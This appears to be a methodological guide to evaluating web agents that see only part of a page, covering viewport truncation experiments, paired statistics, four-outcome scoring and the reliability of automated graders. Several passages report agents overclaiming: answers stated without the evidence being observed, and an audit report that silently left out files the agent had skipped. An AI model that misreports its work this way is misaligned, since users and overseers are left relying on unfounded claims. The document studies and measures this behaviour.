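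For the returns page, the question could be "Is there an exception for sale items?" The best response depends on what the agent has and whether it can get more:

| Place of the exception | One viewport, scrolling forbidden | One viewport, scrolling allowed | Full page supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | "Yes" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Off-screen | "Not in the part I have read" | Scroll, then "Yes" | "Yes" |
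| Absent | "Not in the part I have read" | Scroll to the end, then "No" | "No" |

Absent-answer pages catch agents that always guess "Yes", a strategy that would be right on every page with an exception. Like the control page in the prompt test, they also expose agents that hedge whenever they find no exception. The check for hedging requires that the agent received the full page, so that the right answer is a plain "No".

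Absent-answer pages also provide a check on the experiment. If scrolling is forbidden and the pages are the same height, a viewport agent receives the same input from the off-screen and absent versions. If its answers to the two versions differ by more than ordinary run-to-run variation, information about the off-screen content is reaching the agent.

Researchers should run the versions with and without scrolling separately, because the completeness statement can lead the agent to the answer if scrolling is allowed, but otherwise can only stop it from claiming too much.

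To forbid scrolling, the harness should remove the scroll action and tell the agent that it can't scroll, because an ignored scroll request can look like the end of the page. When scrolling is allowed, the truncated text has to update after each scroll, just as the screenshot does.

### An invented example

Suppose researchers ask 100 questions whose answers are all off-screen, with scrolling allowed and no completeness statement. All the numbers in this example are invented:

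| Observation | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Viewport screenshot | 40 |
| Text cut to the same viewport | 42 |
| Images of the full page | 88 |
| Full text | 95 |

A headline would report that text beats vision by 55 points. The cut text shows where that gap comes from:

- Going from the screenshot to the cut text changes only the medium: 42 − 40 = 2 points.
- Going from the cut text to the full text changes only the content supplied: 95 − 42 = 53 points.

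Better vision would therefore do little for an agent that sees one viewport at a time. The medium has a larger effect when the comparison goes through the full-page images, where the content accounts for 88 − 40 = 48 points and the medium for 95 − 88 = 7. The effect is larger there because the agent always receives the answer and can then misread it or fail to use it. With one viewport, most attempts fail before the agent receives the answer. A report should give both calculations.

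To estimate the effect of the signal, the researchers run the viewport screenshots again with an accurate statement, such as "The screenshot shows the top 900 of 5,400 pixels." The agent can scroll in both versions. If it now gets 70 right instead of 40, the statement raises its score by 30 points.

These 30 points are a partial recovery of the loss caused by the missing content, so they are not a third component to add to the 53 and the 2. The statement contains none of the missing text, but it can prompt the agent to fetch it.

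Researchers can check the scroll logs to see whether that happened. Suppose the agent brought the answer into view on 45 questions without the statement and 78 with it, and answered about 90% of those questions correctly in both cases (40 of 45 and 70 of 78). Then the statement helped by making the agent scroll, without making it any better at reading.

Repeating the comparison with cut text would show whether the statement's effect depends on the medium. If the score with text rose from 42 to 73, a gain of 31 points, the statement would work about equally well with text and pictures.

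### Checking that the cut took effect

Comparing cut and complete observations is informative only if the harness actually cut something. *Harness or Model?*, a coding-agent study from August 2026, is a cautionary example. In a small test of two output limits on 12 tasks, it found that the lower limit hardly changed cost or token use, and it reported that truncation didn't explain the cost difference between the harnesses.

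In September, they withdrew that conclusion, partly because they couldn't tell from their logs whether any output had reached the lower limit. The two sets of runs also took place on different days and differed in the number of repeats and how many ran at once. The intervals for the lower limit's effect on cost were also wide, ranging in one of the two configurations from a 20% reduction to a 53% increase. *Harness or Model?* now calls the test inconclusive and recommends recording each output's original length and whether the limit applied.

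For web pages, the harness should save exactly what it sent to the model, along with the page height, viewport height and scroll position. A program can then check each question. If the answer is off-screen, the relevant sentence must be missing from the first observation but present in the full text and full-page images. The completeness statement must have reached the model and matched the page.

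Reflex's test shows why the saved images matter. Reflex wrote in one post that the three missed reviews were "below the visible fold", but in the other that each request carried "a full-page screenshot". If the screenshots did cover the full page, the agent was shown the reviews and overlooked them, which is a different error from not being shown them. "Full-page" may just be loose wording, but the only way to find out is to check the images.

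### Saved pages and equal budgets

Prices, pop-ups and layout on live websites can change between runs, so a vision agent and a text agent may not get the same page. Testing both on saved copies avoids this. WebMall hosts its shops locally, BreakingWeb resets its sites before each run, and *WARC-Bench* (2025) uses web-archive files.

*Beyond Pixels* (Schiepanski and Piël, 2025) is a good model for the version without scrolling. A person completed 18 tasks on real websites while software saved the page before each input. Each of the 52 saved moments included the HTML, a plain screenshot and a screenshot with marked elements. GPT-4o then had to name the element to use next. It succeeded 73% of the time with shortened HTML and 67% with marked screenshots. The screenshots covered the full page, so they included content that would have been below the viewport.

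A saved screenshot can't scroll, so the test that allows scrolling needs a working copy of each page, including its scripts. The researchers can edit that copy to make three versions of the page: one with the sale exception at the top, one with it 2,700 pixels down, and one with neutral text of the same length in its place. This keeps the page height and the question constant. Using invented policies also prevents a model from answering from its memory of a real shop.

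Equal budgets are hard to define. Enomoto and colleagues allowed 15 steps per task. A vision agent that scrolls one screen at a time uses five of them to reach the end of the returns page, while an agent with the full text uses none. The vision agent therefore has fewer steps left for the rest of the task. Equal limits on tokens or time would favour different agents.

The best limit for isolating a cause is one high enough that agents rarely reach it. BreakingWeb's limit of 40 actions ended fewer than 1% of the text agents' runs. BreakingWeb also reran 36 failed Opus runs that had reached the limit, allowing 60 actions and more time, and 28 failed again. When comparing products, evaluators should set the limit to match what a customer would accept and report how often each agent reached it.

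An agent can find the correct solution before it runs out of time, so correctness and finishing in time are separate results. In *Harness or Model?*, 22 of the 81 graded runs that the time limit cut off had already produced a correct solution.

### How many questions, runs and websites?

Every agent should answer the same questions on the same pages, and the analysis should compare their answers question by question. Some questions are hard for any agent, and this pairing removes that shared difficulty from the comparison. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that pairing makes the estimated difference between agents more precise without requiring more data.

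Take the 2-point gap between screenshots and cut text in the invented example. Suppose the agent was right only with text on b = 9 of the n = 100 questions and only with the screenshot on c = 7. The standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(16 − 0.04) / 100 ≈ 4.0 points.

The 95% interval then runs from about −6 to +10 points. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would give a standard error of 7.0 points and an interval from −12 to +16. Even with pairing, 100 questions are too few to tell whether a 2-point effect of the medium is real, though they are easily enough to detect a 53-point effect of content.

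An agent's results also vary between identical runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst runs of each configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should in theory make a model's output repeatable, didn't remove the variation.

Three runs are often too few to rank similar agents. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), another study of coding agents, the weaker of two combinations came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible three-run comparisons. Detecting the widest gap between two agents on the same model would have taken about 66 runs of each.

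But repeating questions can't replace adding new ones. If questions differ in difficulty with variance σ_b², and repeated answers to one question vary with variance σ_w², then the variance of the average score over n questions with T runs each is

(σ_b² + σ_w² / T) / n.

More runs shrink only the second term, as *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) points out, while more questions shrink both. In a paired comparison, the same formula applies to the differences between the agents. The researcher should average the runs for each question before comparing the agents, because treating 100 questions with five runs each as 500 independent results would make the error look too small.

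Questions from one website aren't independent either. If a shop has an unusual layout, an agent may fail on all its pages. The design effect, a standard correction, shows how much this matters:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where m is the number of questions per website and ICC is the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar the agents' differences are within a website. Suppose the ICC is 0.2, again an invented number. With 100 questions on 5 websites, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the test has only the precision of about 21 independent questions.

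The correlation has to be measured, because it can vary greatly even within one benchmark. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports the design effect for nine pairs of language models on a large knowledge test, with the questions grouped by subject. The median was 1.88, but one pair reached 31.5 because the gap between its two models came mostly from a few subjects.

A common way to get a valid confidence interval is to resample whole websites instead of single questions, which the model-comparison software library *evalci* (2026) supports. Another is to fit a statistical model that gives each website its own baseline. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) warns that such a model assumes correlation is equally strong within every group (here, every website), and suggests checking the result against a direct calculation.

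Neither method can make up for having very few websites. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for standard errors that allow for grouping. With 11 to 20 groups, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time can do so 8% to 12% of the time. BreakingWeb has seven websites, and the intervals for its main results are calculated by resampling tasks, so they don't show how much the results would change on other sites. However, the ranking of intervention types stayed broadly similar when the researchers left out any one site.

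Spreading the questions over more websites is therefore better. With two questions on each of 50 websites and the same correlation of 0.2, the design effect falls to 1.2, and the 100 questions are equivalent to about 83 independent ones instead of 21.

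## How should answers be scored and errors traced to a cause?

Suppose the returns page has an exception for sale items that the agent never reached. If a test scores answers only as right or wrong, "Not in the part I have read" counts the same as "There is no exception for sale items." The first answer tells the customer to keep looking, while the second could leave them with shoes they can't return. A test of partly visible pages therefore needs at least four outcomes:

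- **Correct:** the answer is true of the whole page.
- **Wrong and unqualified:** the answer is false and isn't limited to what the agent saw. False absences and false totals belong here.
- **Limited to what was seen:** the agent reports what it saw and makes clear that it hasn't read everything.
- **Declined:** the agent gives no answer about the page.

Researchers should decide how to score borderline wordings before the test. "I found no exception" is literally true if the agent read only one screen, but most customers would take it as a "No". In one audit described in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, GPT-5.6-terra opened 75 of 100 files. Its report didn't claim to cover every file, but it also didn't mention the 25 it had skipped, which the study classes as an "omission". By the same logic, "I found no exception" should count as unqualified unless the agent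 says how much of the page it read.

An answer can also be true without being justified. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), a test of how language models handle missing information, accepts a negative answer only if the evidence covers everything the question asks about. Otherwise the right answer is "Unknown". An agent that reads one screen and says "No" may be right by luck, so a test should record both whether the answer was true and whether the agent had enough evidence for it.

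### Four measures and an invented example

The measures below depend on what counts as enough evidence for an answer. For the question "Is there an exception for sale items?", seeing the exception is enough to answer "Yes", but answering "No" requires seeing the whole page.

False-absence rate = flat denials of something on the page that the agent never received / questions where the page contains it

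Share of the page observed = height covered by at least one screenshot / height of the page

Accuracy given the evidence = correct answers with enough evidence / all questions with enough evidence

Needless abstention = limited or declined answers with enough evidence / all questions with enough evidence

The share of the page observed must count any area that appears in several screenshots only once. An agent that scrolls down the returns page three times, by Google's default of 300 pixels each time, has four screenshots with a combined height of 3,600 pixels, but they cover only the top 1,800 pixels, or a third of the page.

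Here are invented results for an agent that answered the question on 100 pages, 60 of which had an exception:

| Page, and what the agent received | Questions | Average share observed | Correct | Wrong, unqualified | Limited | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception, received | 40 | 70% | 34 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Exception, not received | 20 | 35% | 2 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| No exception, whole page received | 30 | 100% | 24 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
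| No exception, part of the page received | 10 | 40% | 7 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 69% | 67 | 17 | 13 | 3 |

The false-absence rate is 12 / 60 = 20%. The agent had enough evidence on the 70 questions in the first and third rows, so its accuracy given the evidence is (34 + 24) / 70 = 83%, and its needless-abstention rate is (2 + 5) / 70 = 10%.

The 20% false-absence rate depends on how often the agent missed the exception and how it answered when it missed it. The agent missed the exception 20 times and flatly denied that there was one in 12 of those cases, or 60%. If it scrolled further and missed only 10 exceptions, the false-absence rate would fall to 10% even if the 60% stayed the same. A report should give both figures, because the false-absence rate measures the risk to customers and the share of misses that end in a flat denial measures the agent's honesty about what it has read.

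The overall accuracy of 67% overstates the agent's performance, because nine of the 67 correct answers had no proper basis. On the 30 pages where the agent lacked the evidence, it answered "No" without qualification 19 times, and seven of those answers were correct only because the unread part happened to contain no exception. The other two baseless correct answers were lucky guesses of "Yes".

Combining the results into one score requires deciding how much an abstention is worth, as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out. Suppose one agent gets 67 answers right and 17 wrong, while a more cautious agent gets 58 right and 5 wrong and withholds 37. The cautious agent scores lower on plain accuracy, 58 to 67, but higher if each wrong answer subtracts a point, 53 to 50.

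The paper's solution is to compare error rates when both systems answer the same share of questions. If the first agent states its confidence in each answer, the researcher can keep its 63 most confident answers and compare the number of errors among them with the cautious agent's 5 errors in 63 answers.

### Successful answers without the evidence

On real websites, many good answers are not supported by the evidence the agent observed. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 220 tasks on live English and Korean sites. For each task, people listed the facts an agent would have to check, such as a price or a size. A model then used the saved screenshots to answer three yes-or-no questions: did the answer complete the task (*s*), did the agent observe the required evidence (*e*), and did that evidence support the answer's main claims (*g*)?

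The benchmark reports the averages of *s*, *s* × *e* and *s* × *e* × *g*, so each measure is stricter than the last. These are the results for four of the agents on the 70 English tasks:

| Agent | Completed the task | Also observed the evidence | Also supported its claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 87.1% | 70.0% | 55.7% |
| Claude | 80.0% | 57.1% | 35.7% |
| GPT | 70.0% | 61.4% | 51.4% |
| MolmoWeb-8B | 57.1% | 51.4% | 45.7% |

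Claude comes second in the first column and last in the third. In one run, an unnamed agent had to find out what the health site WebMD says about burnout. It reached only a list of loosely related search results, but reported that WebMD recognises burnout as a medical condition. Nam and colleagues call such cases "Hallucinated Success". They account for about one in eight of Gemini's runs across both languages. Three people reviewed 27 of these cases, and all three agreed in 25 that required evidence was missing.

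These rates aren't specific to off-screen content, because the missing evidence was often on a page the agent never opened. The harness also gave agents some text with each screenshot, but the grader used only the screenshots, so a few claims graded "unsupported" may have come from that text.

Fully supported answers didn't always take more steps. On the Korean tasks, Gemini's successful runs averaged 18.9 steps, but those with fully supported answers averaged 15.9. A high step count is therefore poor evidence that an agent checked its answer.

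### Tracing one wrong answer

To find the cause of an error, a developer can ask four questions in order and stop at the first "no":

| Question | How to check | What a "no" means |
|---|---|---|
| Was the evidence on the page? | Search a saved copy, including closed sections and scrolling panels | The answer key is wrong, or the content never loaded |
| Was it ever in an observation? | Compare its position with the scroll log, then inspect what the model received | The agent stopped early, a scroll failed, or the harness cut the content |
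| Could the model transcribe it? | Ask the same model, in a new request, to copy out the text in the image | The text was too small, covered or unclear |
| Did the answer use it? | Compare the answer with the evidence, then repeat the question with the transcript in place of the image | The model could read the evidence but failed to use it |

If the harness dropped the relevant screenshot before the model answered, the developer should record the error separately, because the fix is a longer history or better notes, not more scrolling.

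### Seeing a value and using it

In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, the study of agents using a chemistry simulator, Zhang and colleagues apply this kind of tracing to thousands of runs. The simulator always gives the same output for the same input, so the researchers could rerun all 11,007 of the agents' simulations and check three things on multiple-choice questions with numerical answers:

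- **Build (*p*):** did any of the agent's simulations print the correct value?
- **Exposure (*s*):** if so, did the agent receive that value in a tool result?
- **Closure (*c*):** if it received the value, did it choose the correct answer?

Accuracy is then *p* × *s* × *c*, plus the share of answers that were correct without the value in view. The results for GPT-5.2 were:

| How the agent received the report | Build | Exposure | Closure | Product |
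|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly in the tool result | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% | 60% |
| As a file with a table of contents | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% | 47% |
| As a file, with an instruction to answer from the report | 63.1% | 95.4% | 98.8% | 59% |

Moving the report to a file barely changed what the agent computed, but the agent used the correct value less often. Instead of the report, it often read its own file, which gave the same result with more digits. In one GPT-5.1 run, the report gave 2.751 and the agent's file gave 2.75065. The agent cut off the extra digits instead of rounding and chose 2.750.

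Instructing GPT-5.2 to round correctly left closure at about 82%, while telling it which file to trust raised closure to about 99%. Without separate rates for each stage, a developer could easily have mistaken this for a rounding problem and chosen the wrong fix.

To confirm the cause, the researchers stopped earlier GPT-5.2 runs just after the first successful simulation and continued each one under both conditions. Over 393 continuations per condition, accuracy was 71.2% with the report in the tool result and 61.8% with the table of contents, a loss of 9.4 points (95% interval: 4.6 to 14.5).

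The formula also works for the invented returns test. On the 60 pages with an exception, *p* is 1 because the researcher put the exception there. The agent received the exception on 40 of those pages and answered correctly on 34 of the 40, so the product is 1 × 0.67 × 0.85 = 57%. The two lucky guesses bring the total to 60%. Raising exposure to 90% would raise the product to 77%, while perfect use of the evidence would raise it only to 67%. Getting this agent to scroll more should therefore come before improving how it reads.

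Tracing text in images is harder than finding a number in a log, and even for numbers, the automatic labels matched a manual reading in only 52 of 58 cases. A planted exception makes tracing easier because the researcher knows its exact position and can compare that with the scroll log.

Improving one stage can also make a later one worse. Röder, Juneja and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents*, tested an agent that processed each section of a page separately and then chose among the proposed actions. With GPT-4o, listing the candidate elements as text raised the accuracy of the proposals from 62.9% to 69.6%, but the accuracy of the final choice fell from 54.3% to 51.0%. The list led the model to propose an action in almost every section, which left more wrong options to choose from. A harness that sends a long page in separate slices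 could have the same problem if the model names a "cheapest charger" for each slice.

### When the benchmark is wrong

A run scored as a failure may have succeeded, so it helps to check the score before tracing the error. Many benchmarks score runs with fixed rules, such as requiring a certain string in the answer. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared such rules with expert judgments and found that the rules recognised only 55.9% of successful runs. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rules rejected a full sentence naming Acadia National Park because they required the name alone.

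Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. They found that 23 of the verdicts were wrong (15.3%, 95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 runs (10.7%), the agent had succeeded but the evaluator rejected the result. In the other 7 (4.7%), the task was broken. For instance, one agent looking for a restaurant met a search-engine error and then a CAPTCHA. Another 5 runs remained unclear.

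Two models labelled every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every run the models disagreed on. The rate of wrong verdicts in this harder subset ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% depending on the annotator, so 15.3% is a rough estimate.

The contents of the saved record affected these judgments. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots but kept the actions and written reasoning, one model changed 12 of its verdicts and the other changed 13. The number of evaluator errors detected fell from 14 to 8 for one model and from 10 to 6 for the other. A text log can record that an agent clicked "Save" without showing whether the page accepted the change. For the returns page, it might record a scroll without showing that the page never moved.

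Among the 122 genuine failures, 36 involved repeating an action that had no effect. In one, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen stayed the same. Dong and colleagues suggest that a simple program could flag such runs by checking for repeated actions and unchanged screens, though they haven't tested one. Their categories include stopping too early and failing to verify, but not unseen content, so researchers studying partial views would need to add that category.

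The audit covers only recorded failures, so it can't show how often benchmarks accept a bad run. Those wrongly accepted runs matter more for false absences.

### Models as graders

Many benchmarks use a model to decide whether a run succeeded, because people are slow and fixed rules are too rigid. In 2025, Lù and colleagues tested 12 of these graders on 1,302 runs. None reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each grader accepted were failures.

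The graders often repeated the agent's mistake. In one task, the user wanted the item in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second item in the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the grader agreed. GPT-4o mini's precision as a grader was 64.5% with the final screenshot and 60.7% with no view of the page, so it was probably relying mostly on the agent's own account.

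Graders may also receive only part of the run. In the setup described in *FocusMem* (2026), the WebVoyager grader gets the agent's answer and the last five screenshots. If the agent sees the sale exception and then takes six more screenshots, the grader doesn't get the screenshot that shows it. WebJudge, another common grader, selects up to 50 relevant screenshots but doesn't read the final answer, so it can't tell "There is no exception" from "Not in the part I have read."

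Sending the grader every screenshot doesn't solve this, because if the agent never scrolled, the grader also has only the top of the page. Checkers in the archive experiment similarly accepted false answers based on the same incomplete text. Long runs also make the requests very large. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) describes requests with hundreds of screenshots, about 500 megabytes in all, which worked only with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models.

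Newer graders select evidence more carefully. The grader in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) writes a list of criteria from the task, scores every screenshot against each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. On 140 runs, it accepted 1% of those that people had judged failures, compared with 45% for the WebVoyager grader and 22% for WebJudge. But it also rejected 32% of the successful runs. When the WebVoyager grader used the same newer model as this grader, it accepted 10% of the failures but rejected 44% of the successes.

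Being able to search a run helps some graders and hurts others. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) paired recordings of desktop tasks with either the right instruction or a slightly different one. On the hard set, GPT-5.5 scored 68.6% when it received the recording in one request and 80.9% when it could inspect the recording with tools. Qwen 3.6 27B fell from 77.6% to 70.4%. Guessing would give 50%. The harness also changed in other ways when the tools were added, so the tools may not be the whole cause of these differences.

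A better design lets the grader find evidence that the agent missed. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that can inspect the files, databases and screen left after a run. It marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown, and never accepts the agent's claim of success as sufficient proof. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, it accepted 13.9% of failed runs, half the rate of a grader that reviewed only the record of the run. It decided on 78% of the runs and abstained on the rest.

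A program can do most of the scoring for the returns test. Because the researchers planted the exception, the program can check whether the page contained it and whether it appeared in an observation. A model given the correct answer can then sort each answer into one of the four outcomes by its wording. People should still label a random sample of accepted and rejected answers to measure how often the model wrongly accepts or rejects one.

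### What to log and publish

The logs have to let someone else repeat the tracing without running the agent again:

| What to save | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| A working copy of each page, its height, and the position of the relevant text | Checking that the evidence existed |
| The exact image or text sent at each step, after any resizing or cutting | Checking what the model received |
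| The viewport height, and the scroll position before and after each action | Calculating the share observed and finding failed scrolls |
| The same measurements for panels that scroll separately | Finding content that the page's own scroll position misses |
| Which earlier observations were still in the input | Separating unseen content from dropped content |
| For each cut, the original length, the length kept, and any notice | Finding silent truncation |
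| All prompts, tool descriptions and page-state text | Checking what the model was told about completeness |
| The full answer, the grader's prompt and verdict, and the evidence the grader received | Checking the score itself |

Capture times matter too, because a screenshot taken a second before the page is saved may lack content that the saved page contains. Dong and colleagues also recommend publishing the software versions, prices and evaluation date.

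A report should describe the grader in as much detail as the agent. Rosset and colleagues list a default limit of 30 screenshots for the WebVoyager grader, compared with five in the other setup, so readers can't tell from the grader's name alone what it was given.

Along with any headline score, researchers should publish the count of each outcome for each kind of page, as in the invented table. A shop that considers one false "No" as bad as ten needless warnings can then calculate its own ranking.
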